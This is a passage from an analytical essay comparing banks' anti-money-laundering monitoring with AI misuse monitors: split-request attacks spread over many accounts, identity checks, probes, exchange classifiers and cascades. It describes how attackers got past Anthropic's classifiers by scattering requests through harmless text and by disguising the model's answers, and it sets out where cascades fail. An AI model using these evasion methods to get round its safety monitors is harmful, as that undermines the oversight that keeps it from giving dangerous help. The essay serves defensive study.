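| Ready-made safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Search for similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of requests across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
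| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| AI judge that sees the forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger of neutral descriptions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching with known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, one shared ledger | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The policies that stayed within both limits stopped almost nothing. The running summary blocked nearly two-thirds of the harmless requests, so its results on unfamiliar tasks are less impressive than they look. For three of the policies, no threshold caught anything without blocking too many harmless requests.

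The last row shows most clearly that the monitors lacked information about who would combine the answers. The policy in that row was given the exact piece each request would supply, information no real service has, and it kept one running total for all users. It stopped every attack but blocked over a fifth of the harmless requests, because it combined questions from unrelated people. When it kept a separate total for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded. A hypothetical version also given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked nobody else.

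Most of the realistic monitors identified the subject of a request well. Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the typical monitor blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched harmless requests.

### How far the result reaches

That ratio of about one is partly a result of the study's design. For each piece, Sun and colleagues rotated which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so the wording could not reveal the attacker. This is a sensible way to study the worst case, since an attacker can choose innocent wording. The shared payment methods in Anthropic's report suggest that actual attackers are often careless, but the report covers only attackers Anthropic found, who may be more careless than the rest.

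The choice of tasks also makes defence harder, because the main set includes only the 91 of 262 qualified tasks that had at least ten harmless requests for every piece. If a real task depends on something that hardly anyone legitimately asks about, a service can refuse that piece while turning away few legitimate users. Since AI models wrote the harmless requests, the 11,393 figure doesn't measure how many real people want these things. With only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the running summary limited attack success on unfamiliar tasks to about 40% at the first attempt.

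Tasks may also share pieces, so that refusing one piece disrupts several tasks. When Sun and colleagues assumed that 80% of pieces were shared, the share of harmless requests that had to be refused to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%. This reduction is too small to change the conclusion.

In one respect the set-up makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because no harmless user in it ever collects all the pieces of a forbidden task. Some real harmless users do, as with the robot questions, so no real monitor could match the perfect result of the hypothetical one that knows who combines the answers.

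The monitors in the experiment were also modest. Those that used an AI judge relied on a small model because a larger one would have cost too much to run on so many requests. A larger model had trouble with a related task, though, with an AUC of 0.76 when deciding whether a small set of requests completed a task. Better judges would improve the results in the middle rows of the table, but they couldn't overcome the theorem's limit while the attacker's requests remain indistinguishable from harmless ones.

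The most questionable assumption is that an attacker can always get new, unconnected accounts. Sun and colleagues count the accounts used but don't assign them a cost. The assumption would be absurd for a bank customer who needs another smurf. It is closer to the truth for AI services, though companies can make such accounts harder to get.

### Raising the price

Sun and colleagues suggest several remedies, including reliable identity checks, payment requirements, limits on use and authorisation for particular purposes. All of them either give the service information it can't get from the requests or restrict what users can do with the answers.

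Raising the price of accounts would hurt large campaigns most. Suppose identity checks raise the price of a usable account from $2 to $200 (invented figures). A campaign with 24,000 accounts would pay $4.8 million instead of $48,000. Someone who needs four accounts for one harmful task would pay $800 instead of $8, which might deter a bored teenager but not a determined criminal. In banking, adding up cash transactions over longer periods also hurts large operations most.

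An identity check also links the account to a person. If four verified people each asked for one piece, investigators would have four people to question, as they do with smurfs. The check is a weaker deterrent when the name belongs to a victim of identity theft, or to someone who rented out an account and never saw the requests. Renting out an account is also easier than carrying cash to a bank, since the owner doesn't have to go anywhere.

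Resellers are a bigger gap. If a proxy service passes on requests from thousands of customers, the AI company learns nothing about those customers by verifying the proxy. Some legitimate intermediaries could identify their own customers and give the AI company a stable code for each, which would let it add up each customer's requests without learning names. A business that makes money by hiding its customers has no reason to cooperate, so the AI company would have to find and close its accounts.

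Like prices, a low daily allowance for new accounts would slow a distiller that needs millions of answers but wouldn't affect an account that sends one request. A waiting period before sensitive requests would do more against small tasks, at least until sellers started offering accounts that had already waited. But it would also delay every honest new user.

Verified access for sensitive work looks like the most promising remedy, because it is meant to create the favourable case in the theorem. The service can recognise honest specialists and refuse certain pieces of a task to everybody else. It only needs to restrict one essential piece, preferably the one with the fewest honest users.

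The number of people affected could be small. In one simulated mix of traffic, requests for the pieces made up only 0.061% of all harmless requests. The perfect shared ledger blocked about a quarter of them, or roughly 155 in every million harmless requests. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring blocked requests as a share of all harmless requests makes a restrictive policy look mild, since the whole burden falls on the people who need those answers. That is a good reason to offer them verification instead of a plain refusal, and to restrict only work where misuse could do serious damage.

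Verified access works only for dangers that somebody has identified beforehand, and the company has to guess correctly which piece is both necessary and rare. The verification also has to be sound. Anthropic's experience with research, education and startup programmes suggests that some people will pretend to qualify for access meant for deserving users. OpenAI's trusted access for biology relied on an approved organisation as well as the individual, which probably makes pretending harder.

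### Privacy and access

Identity checks would connect a legal name to everything a person asks. Cash deposits can reveal a good deal about someone, but conversations with an AI model may cover illness, debts, a failing marriage or political opinions that are dangerous to hold. A leak or a government demand could expose all of it. Some people would stop asking, including people with good reasons to ask privately.

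AI companies can already identify some users without a formal identity check. Anthropic used information attached to requests to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, a company accused of running a fraudulent network. The same methods could identify a journalist or dissident who opened an account under another name.

Sun and colleagues mention a privacy-preserving credential as one compromise. A trusted organisation could check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then issue one that the AI service can verify without learning the person's name. The service could add up requests made with that credential, and an attacker couldn't easily get a hundred of them. But the requests may reveal who the person is, and the mathematics doesn't prevent the owner from lending the credential to someone else.

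Checks that accept only certain documents also exclude people who don't have them, just as cash reporting most burdens people who rely on cash. Verified access through approved organisations favours staff at large universities and companies over independent researchers, students and small firms in poorer countries. A security researcher who works alone may need a sensitive answer as much as one at a large company but have much more trouble proving it.

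These objections are strongest against identifying everybody for every use. Most questions to an AI service contribute nothing to a dangerous task, so collecting names adds little protection and creates a record that someone could abuse. But when a very harmful task requires a piece that is rare in honest work, it seems reasonable to ask the few people who need that piece to identify themselves. They should be able to appeal if the company turns them down, and the company should store their identity documents separately from the record of what they asked.

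## How banks moved to networks and many features, and what they gained

Checking customers' identities doesn't by itself expose smurfs, because each may be a real person making a small deposit into a genuine account. To find out who is behind the deposits, a bank has to look for connections between its customers' activities. The fourth prediction was that monitors would move from one measured quantity to many features and then to networks. Banks began this shift long before AI services, and some have published results.

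### From a rule to a score

According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, the fixed rules that banks started with let analysts see at once why a rule raised an alert, and let supervisors check which risk it covers. But a rule about cash ignores who the customer is, so it treats a restaurant that deposits $9,000 a day like a student who does the same.

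Customer risk profiles help with this by recording facts such as occupation, income and expected turnover, so the bank can set different limits for different groups. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested profiles on about 3 million simulated transactions among 50,000 people and merchants. Adding profiles raised the AUC of two standard models by 0.09 and 0.30. On an older simulated dataset the gains were smaller, and one model got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues built TransXion partly to study customers who act out of character, so it is probably a favorable test of profiles.

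To train a supervised model, a bank labels old cases, for example by whether it filed a SAR, and describes each customer's activity as a set of numerical features. A computer then finds the feature weights that best separate the two groups. The bank uses the model to score current customers and investigates those above a threshold.

Here is an invented model with three features, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if not:

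*z* = −4 + 2*a* + 2*b* + 3*c*, and score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

| Customer | *a*: cash just under $10,000 | *b*: cash doesn't fit the profile | *c*: most money leaves within two days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Student | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Student who makes smaller deposits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model flags both students but not the restaurant. A monitor that looked only for deposits just under $10,000 would flag the restaurant and miss the second student. Using many features helps mainly because someone who changes one of them may still stand out on the others.

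Working models use far more features. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) measured totals over an hour, a day and a week, the balance between money in and money out, how many people an account deals with, and how irregular the gaps between its payments are. Many models also learn combinations of features. In the Dutch Banking Association's example, deposits that look like structuring matter more when the customer then sends money to a high-risk country.

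The training labels are a weak point because a SAR records a bank's suspicion, not a proven crime, and the model learns to treat any scheme that analysts missed as normal behaviour. The Dutch Banking Association admits that there is no gold standard for labels. An account closure isn't necessarily a more accurate label than a SAR.

### Five ordinary deposits

Scoring customers one at a time can still miss smurfs if nothing looks odd in any single account. Suppose five people deposit cash and, within a few days, send nearly all of it to account X:

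```
Ana    $4,000 cash  →  $3,900 ─┐
Ben    $3,500 cash  →  $3,400 ─┤
Carla  $4,200 cash  →  $4,100 ─┼─→  Account X  →  $19,000 abroad
Dev    $3,800 cash  →  $3,700 ─┤
Ella   $4,100 cash  →  $4,000 ─┘
```

Ana's deposit is far below $10,000, and the sale of an old car would explain it. The same is true of the other four deposits. In a graph, each account is a node and each payment is an edge, drawn as an arrow from payer to recipient. Several arrows pointing to one account form a pattern called fan-in. It is suspicious here because five people who had just deposited cash each sent all but $100 of it to X, and X sent nearly everything abroad.

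Fan-in alone proves little, because a landlord with five tenants and a football club treasurer collecting money for a trip both show the same pattern. But tenants usually pay from their wages and spend the rest on other things, so a useful graph model has to combine the shape of the network with facts about the accounts in it.

A graph neural network is a type of model built for this. It works in rounds. Suppose it starts by giving each account a 1 if it recently took in cash and sent most of it on, and a 0 if not. In the first round, it adds up the values of the accounts that paid X and gets 5. For the landlord, it gets 0. In the second round, it passes each total back to the payers, so Ana's record now shows that she paid an account that collects from five people like her. The model can then give Ana a high score even though nothing in her own account has changed. In practice, the model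 uses many features and learns how to combine them.

According to the Dutch Banking Association, banks mainly use graph methods to prepare data for other models. A bank might count how many recent cash depositors have paid each account and feed that count into an ordinary supervised model.

The method works only if somebody can see the whole graph. If Ana and the others use five different banks, each bank sees one customer deposit some cash and pay somebody. X's bank sees five incoming payments but has no record of the cash. Two projects tested what banks would gain by filling in the missing parts.

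### Two simulations, two very different gains

The BIS Innovation Hub is the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) reported detecting up to three times more laundering, and up to 80% fewer false positives. The hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), run jointly with the Bank of England, found only 12% more illicit accounts, or 26% more when the type of laundering was new to the model. Both projects used simulated data, but they compared different things.

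| | Aurora | Hertha |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 155,250 people and companies | 1.8 million accounts |
| Period | Two months | One year, 308 million transactions |
| Area | Six countries, 29 institutions | One country, eight banks |
| Kinds of laundering | 2 | 10 |
| Starting point | Rules, each institution alone | Machine learning, each bank alone |
| Found at the start | Up to 25% of launderers | 44% of illicit accounts |
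| Improved system | Graph model with payments from all six countries | Banks' models plus scores from the payment system |
| Found by the improved system | About 80% | 49% |

Aurora's threefold gain came from a better model and data from more institutions. The full BIS Innovation Hub report on Aurora says that machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as rules did, even when each institution worked alone. That raised the share of launderers found above 50%, and the broader data then raised it to 80%, multiplying it by less than 1.6. The broader data helped more with false positives, which fell by about 40% when institutions worked alone and by about 75% when the model had a whole country's payments.

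Hertha measured what a payment system, which carries transfers between banks, could add when the banks already had machine learning. It therefore left out the change that helped most in Aurora. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports that banks had everything about their own customers, including cash. The payment system had the transfers between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, with codes in place of names. On its own, the payment system found 39% of illicit accounts, fewer than the banks did.

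The gains also depend on the kind of laundering. Aurora simulated smurfing and layering, in which money passes through a series of accounts to hide its origin. Both leave a trail across institutions, which suits a graph model. One of Hertha's ten kinds had no network pattern. The payment system's scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, including fan-in, and for some schemes they doubled the accuracy. They helped much less when a scheme used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

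Hertha also tested how well models find kinds of laundering they weren't trained on. The models trained on seven kinds from the first nine months of data, then had to find those seven and three new ones in the last three months. Banks alone found 52% of the accounts involved in the familiar kinds and 33% of those in the unfamiliar ones. With the payment system's help, they found 57% and 41%. Some of the unfamiliar schemes may have been harder to find anyway, but the drop suggests that new methods would give launderers an advantage until banks retrained their models.

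In Hertha, a model that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from past cases found only 5% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes. A supervised model with the same payment-system data found 31%. Between 92% and 95% of the first model's flags were wrong, because many honest people also do unusual things with their money.

### The trouble with simulated launderers

Simulation lets researchers calculate what share of launderers a model missed, because they know who all the launderers are. A real bank can't do this because it never has a complete list. But the researchers also decide what laundering looks like, so they are only testing whether a model can find the patterns they put in.

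Every laundering scheme in Aurora's data finished within 14 days, so the data would not include someone who made one deposit a week for five weeks. The project also assumed that launderers' methods stayed the same over time. Its records had no gaps, and all institutions used the same format, whereas real banks' formats often differ. Hertha's data came closer to real payments because its designers trained an AI model on anonymised bank records, but experts still had to design the laundering, and the data left out company accounts.

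Nahimana and Gaba used SAML-D, a public simulated dataset. Their study included no Rwandan transactions, despite its title. They warn that simulated data can't fully reproduce missing records, wrong or provisional labels, or launderers who adapt, and they recommend testing on real data before anyone relies on the results.

A graph model's performance can depend heavily on which simulated dataset is used, so a bank could be misled by a single result. Chen and colleagues trained one kind of graph model on four simulated datasets and measured average precision, which is high if a model makes few wrong flags as it finds more of the laundering. A perfect model scores 1. The graph model scored 0.99 on SAML-D, 0.69 and 0.64 on two other datasets, and 0.29 on TransXion.

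SAML-D may be easy for graph models because its simulated payments form an unrealistic network. Real payment networks usually have one very large connected group, but on a typical day SAML-D's largest group contains less than 0.1% of the accounts, compared with 89% in TransXion. In a network this fragmented, a ring of launderers could stand out simply because its members pay one another.

Laundering in SAML-D is hard to detect without the graph. Nahimana and Gaba's best single model raised 72 alerts in the test period, and 64 were correct. About one transaction in a thousand in SAML-D is laundering. If the test period had the same share, it contained roughly 1,400 laundering transactions, and the model found fewer than 5% of them. Combining its score with those of several other models produced 65 alerts, 59 of them correct, which saved investigators a little work but caught slightly less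 laundering.

### Results from live banks

HSBC has the best-known figures from a bank's own customers. It developed a monitoring system with Google and tried it out in 2021. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, HSBC says the system now finds two to four times more financial crime with 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud (2023) used the same two-to-four-times figure to sell the product to other banks. Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, says in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O’Donogue, 2025) that the system produces more than twice as many SARs as the old rules did and finds them four times faster.

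Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, reports nearly the same figures in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) for an unnamed global bank that worked with a cloud provider. Their appearance in a supervisor's report adds some weight, but the figures still come from the bank, so they are not independent confirmation.

If the figures are right, the improvement is large. Suppose the old rules raised 100 alerts and 95 were wrong, a proportion the BIS Innovation Hub says is common in the industry. With 60% fewer wrong alerts and two to four times as many correct ones, the new system would raise 38 wrong alerts and 10 to 20 correct ones. Correct alerts would rise from 5% of the total to between 21% and 34%.

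It is less clear what counts as a correct alert, because HSBC refers to financial crime, Google to "true positive risk" and Ranatunga to SARs. A bank can count its SARs, but it usually doesn't know how many involved a crime. The number of SARs could double because the system is better, crime has increased, or staff file more readily. An outside study that gave investigators alerts from both systems, without telling them which system produced each one, would be far more convincing.

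In one of the HKMA's smaller cases, a digital bank compared the photographs that customers took to open accounts or log in, and found the same unknown person in the pictures of several fraudulent account holders. In another case, photographs showing similar furniture, a similar moving vehicle and customers holding several phones pointed to a criminal group behind more than 200 accounts. The bank reports detecting 30% more mule accounts (accounts that people let criminals use) and receiving 25% fewer monitoring alerts, because it turned more criminals away at the start.

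This links accounts using evidence from outside the transactions, much like the shared payment methods that helped Anthropic connect accounts. It may be more robust than a pattern of payments because the organiser of 200 accounts has to disguise the background, including the sofa, as well as the payments. The next organiser will presumably avoid this link by using a plain wall as the background.

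Joint monitoring by several banks did well in Aurora's simulations, but there is less evidence for it outside simulations. The BIS Innovation Hub cites the Dutch body TMNL as an example of banks analysing transactions together, but Aurora didn't test TMNL's data. After Aurora's first phase, the hub concluded that real-world trials were essential, and in July 2025 it began a second phase meant to run some.

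Banks also find it hard to measure what they miss. The Dutch Banking Association recommends investigating a sample of customers who scored below the alert threshold. Suppose a bank has a million such customers, investigates 500 at random and finds one suspicious case. The best estimate is 2,000 missed cases, but the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 11,000. A larger sample would narrow the range but take investigators away from alerts.

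### Did launderers adapt again?

The Dutch Banking Association says that criminals continuously change their methods to avoid detection. A regional bank in the HKMA report had seen money move through several products and countries in ways designed to escape its rules. These impressions deserve some trust because they come from people who investigate laundering, but they don't measure how launderers responded to graph models.

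Simulations can at least show whether adapting would work. Chen and colleagues took an existing simulated dataset and had a program alter the laundering in it, within limits that kept the payments plausible. In one version, the program received no feedback. In others, it learned from a monitor which changes lowered suspicion. The figures are average precision:

| Laundering patterns | Graph model | Model without a graph |
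|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Altered without feedback | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Altered with feedback from a monitor | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Most of the graph model's drop occurred even when the program had no feedback, which suggests that the model had partly learned the particular shapes in the original data. The model without a graph lost accuracy only when the program had feedback. When the feedback came from a monitor that didn't use graphs, the graph model fell even further, to 0.43. So a launderer might not need access to the bank's own model to evade it, and keeping the model's design secret may protect banks less than they hope.

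Even so, the adapted laundering was far from undetectable, and the program received a suspicion score after each attempt, a large advantage that real launderers don't have. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) also found on simulated data that adaptive laundering cut a graph model's detection score by up to a fifth, and that training the model on such laundering recovered much of the loss.

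Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Shape of Deceit* why searching for fixed shapes works poorly. Money can reach the same final account through a funnel, like the one around account X, or through a chain in which each account pays the next, so two graphs that look quite different can have the same result. Two graphs can also have the same shape when one shows a payroll and the other a crime. Butvinik and colleagues want monitors to recognise what a set of payments achieves, which sounds right, but their essay doesn't test whether a computer can do it.

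Adapting to a graph monitor probably costs more than adapting to a cash limit. A depositor can reduce a deposit from $10,100 to $9,900 at no cost. Changing the shape of a network usually requires more transfers or more account holders, who bring the same costs and risks as extra smurfs. Even if graph models can't stop laundering, they may make it slower and more expensive.

### The rules that stayed

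Machine learning has replaced rules at some banks and supplements them at many others. An award case study by Celent, hosted by Google, describes HSBC's new system as the bank's primary means of monitoring transactions. The regional bank in Hong Kong kept its existing system and added one model that ranks that system's alerts and another that scores customers' behaviour as a whole. The HKMA expects banks to keep rules as part of layered systems.

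Banks first used machine learning to rank the alerts that rules had already raised, according to Nahimana and Gaba. The Dutch Banking Association calls this noise reduction, because the model closes the alerts that look least likely to lead to a SAR. This saves a great deal of work, but it can't find a launderer whom the rules missed. If Ana's deposit never triggered a rule, there is no alert to rank. To find her, the bank has to let the model score every customer and raise its own alerts.

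Banks have good reasons to keep some rules. The law still requires a currency transaction report for cash transactions above $10,000, regardless of how a model scores the customer. The Dutch Banking Association also counts basic structuring among the simple risks that a rule may cover well enough, though it advises banks to test this. Banks can also apply a rule as soon as they hear about a new scheme, while a supervised model must first be trained on past cases.

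Rules are also easier to explain than model scores, though the gap has narrowed because banks can now calculate how much each feature contributed to a score. In one illustration, a customer scores 0.97, and 80% of that comes from the total cash deposited over three months, so the analyst knows to examine those deposits.

The main argument against running rules and models side by side is that the rules keep producing the false alarms the models were supposed to remove. The Dutch Banking Association thinks a long trial with both systems is unnecessary if a bank agrees beforehand on what evidence would justify the change. It also rejects the standard that a new model must find every case the old rules found. If the rules found 100 suspicious cases, a model that finds 150 but misses 10 of those 100 is still an improvement, unless those 10 were the most serious.

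Many features can make unfairness harder to notice. Cross-border payments are a reasonable sign of some kinds of laundering, but migrants who support their families also make them. If investigators were too quick to suspect such customers, a model trained on their decisions will also flag them too often. The Dutch Banking Association suggests comparing how often the model wrongly flags different groups. To do so, a bank may need data on nationality or ethnicity that privacy law restricts.

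Network analysis also raises a privacy objection, since the widest view requires someone to hold or connect almost everyone's payments. Hertha partly addresses this by using codes in place of names, and its results suggest that payment patterns are useful even without personal details. But a year of payments may still reveal who a person is, as may a long list of requests to an AI service.

### How much money is stopped

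All these results concern detection, and better detection doesn't necessarily mean less laundering. After a bank reports an account, an official still has to read the report, and somebody has to freeze the money before it moves. Suppose banks detect $25 of every $100 laundered and the authorities seize $1 of it. If detection rises to $80, as in Aurora, and the authorities act on the same share of cases, they seize $3.20, but if they were already working at full capacity, they still seize $1.

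Launderers can also switch banks. When HSBC closes a suspicious account, its own figures improve, but the customer may open another at a bank with weaker monitoring. However, some people may give up or never try to launder money, and their money doesn't appear in any detection figure.

Authorities recover very little laundered money, according to the available estimates. The BIS Innovation Hub's *BIS concludes Project Aurora, a proof of concept* (2023) puts laundering at 2% to 5% of the world's economic output, or $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year, and annual seizures at less than 1% of that amount. The Hertha report cites a 2024 Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money. These percentages are rough because nobody can count laundered money directly, and the two don't measure exactly the same thing. But even if the actual amount laundered were only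 a fifth of the estimate, authorities would still be recovering less than a tenth of it.

The Hertha report also cites an estimate that banks spend more than $200 billion a year complying with financial crime rules. Recovering 2% of its figure of $3 trillion in laundered money would bring in $60 billion. These figures make it hard to argue that decades of better monitoring have brought laundering under control, though they leave out the benefits of deterring some crime and helping investigators solve other cases.

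## Single-feature and combined classifiers for AI misuse

Banks found more laundering once they stopped relying on the cash amount and measured many things about each customer. Several AI companies now similarly combine two or more classifiers, and in tests the combinations have been harder to evade than single classifiers. But a classifier's score is a different kind of quantity from a cash amount, so combining classifiers helps for somewhat different reasons.

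### What each monitor reads

A keyword filter, which flags any request that contains a listed word, is the AI monitor most like a cash-reporting rule. Users can guess which words are listed and choose others. A topic filter is harder to avoid because it looks for a whole subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it is, a slower and more thorough classifier takes over. Biology homework also sets off the topic filter, but this does little harm because the filter doesn't refuse anything itself.

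A linear probe uses numbers from inside the model instead of the words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and for every token each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*·*x* + *b*, and score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

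Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *z* is the total, called the logit. With activations of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, weights of 2, −1 and 3, and a constant of −4, the logit is 2 − 0.5 + 4.5 − 4 = 2, and the score is 88%. The invented bank model that flagged the two students used the same formula. A single activation usually has no meaning anyone could state, unlike the bank's features, which had plain meanings such as cash that doesn't fit the customer's profile.

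A probe can read one layer of a model or all of them. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. The probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks through, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse. In the researchers' example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe weighs 188,416 activations per token. Because the model has already calculated them, the probe adds only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

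That separate language model is the most expensive kind of monitor. A company can train one on thousands of labelled examples, but then usually has to retrain it when the policy changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes another approach, in which the company gives a model the written policy and has it reason about each case. Such a model can apply a new policy at once, an advantage that banks' fixed rules also have over banks' trained models.

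### One score from thousands of inputs

A monitor that acts on one probe score uses a single feature, like the $10,000 rule. But a depositor can deposit less cash without changing anything else, while any change to the text of a request shifts thousands of activations at once. In this respect, a probe score is more like a bank's overall score for a customer.

An evader still has to get under only one threshold, so any rewording that lowers the combined score enough will work, even if the request is as harmful as before. The probe also has blind spots for kinds of misuse missing from the examples its developers used to set the weights.

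Setting those weights is hard because the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but developers usually have only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since one of the two exchanges is labelled harmful.

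Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight in training to the tokens the probe already scores highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty. They also average the logit over 16 tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger the classifier. Each change improved the probe, which worked best with both.

### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic's earlier system, from 2025, used an input classifier to check the user's request and an output classifier to check the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing revealed two ways around it. Some attackers scattered the parts of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text, and the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, and the output classifier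 missed the meaning because it checked the answer without the request.

This resembles a bank that checks each of five same-day deposits separately. The bank has all the information, but no single check covers enough of it. Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together as the model writes. Anthropic found that scattered requests often became easier to recognise once the model started answering, because the model had to put the parts back together.

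The exchange classifier worked well enough to use without an output classifier, but it took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. Anthropic reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a first classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second, more compute-intensive classifier. In the initial version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that because it has to read every exchange.

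Anthropic then put a linear probe in first place, which made that stage almost free. In the resulting system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a loose threshold, a classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

These invented cases show what the formula does if the system blocks any exchange with a combined logit above 0 and the probe passes on any exchange that it scores above −1:

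| Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | Blocked |
| 2 | −1 | 0.65 | Blocked |
| 2 | −3 | −0.25 | Allowed |
| −2 | Not run | None | Allowed |

An attacker who fools the classifier slightly is still blocked if the probe's score is high, but one who fools it badly gets through anyway. As the last row shows, a cascade never rechecks what its first stage misses. Banks that use machine learning only to rank the alerts from their old rules have the same weakness. Anthropic limits this risk by setting the first threshold low, so the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, roughly 110 times the share that the whole system refuses.

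### Did the newer systems hold up better?

Anthropic tested four systems by paying people to attack them (red-teaming). The attackers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and could earn up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

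| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

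The rates fall steadily but rest on small counts. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that vulnerabilities are found at random. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The data are therefore stronger evidence for reading the question and answer together than for any particular way of combining classifiers.

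For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, gave attackers practice questions with marking criteria, and paid more for methods that worked on every question. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower rates.

Attackers in the programme found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against either cascade. But experts outside the programme found such methods for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system.

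Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model like Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. Banks adopted more complex monitoring mainly to find more crime and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's exchange classifier served similar purposes, but the later changes were mostly meant to offset the extra computing it required.

### What a disguise costs

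Cash keeps its full value when it is split into smaller deposits, but a disguised request to an AI model may get a much worse answer than a plain one, because the model has to infer what the user wants and often has to disguise its reply as well.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss by applying two such disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

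Lowd and Meek assumed that their spammer suffers this kind of loss with every change to a message. The loss gives a classifier some value even if people can get past it, as long as the harmful task requires accurate answers. It particularly hinders beginners, who may miss wrong answers that an expert can spot.

How much protection this gives depends on the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between 32.3% and 49% as a sign that attackers can probably invent disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. Some of the jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues tested still got mostly correct answers, although it's unclear whether they would get past an exchange classifier. More capable models may also lose less of their ability when attackers use a disguise.

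### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 attacks out of 100, and a service blocks anything that either one flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second classifier catches 9 of the 10 attacks that the first misses, so only 1 gets through. If they miss the same 10 attacks, all 10 get through, and the service pays for a second classifier that blocks no additional attacks.

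Blocking every request that either classifier flags also combines their false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-positive rate constant. Suppose each classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The service averages the two scores and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless requests.

| Classifiers used | Correlation between their errors | Harmful requests caught |
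|---|---|---|
| One | None | 46% |
| Two | 0 | 88% |
| Two | 0.5 | 65% |
| Two | 0.8 | 53% |
| Two | 1 | 46% |

Averaging helps because unrelated errors partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is √((1 + *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. It stays at 1 if the errors are identical but falls to 0.71 if they are unrelated, which lets the service use a lower threshold without flagging more harmless requests.

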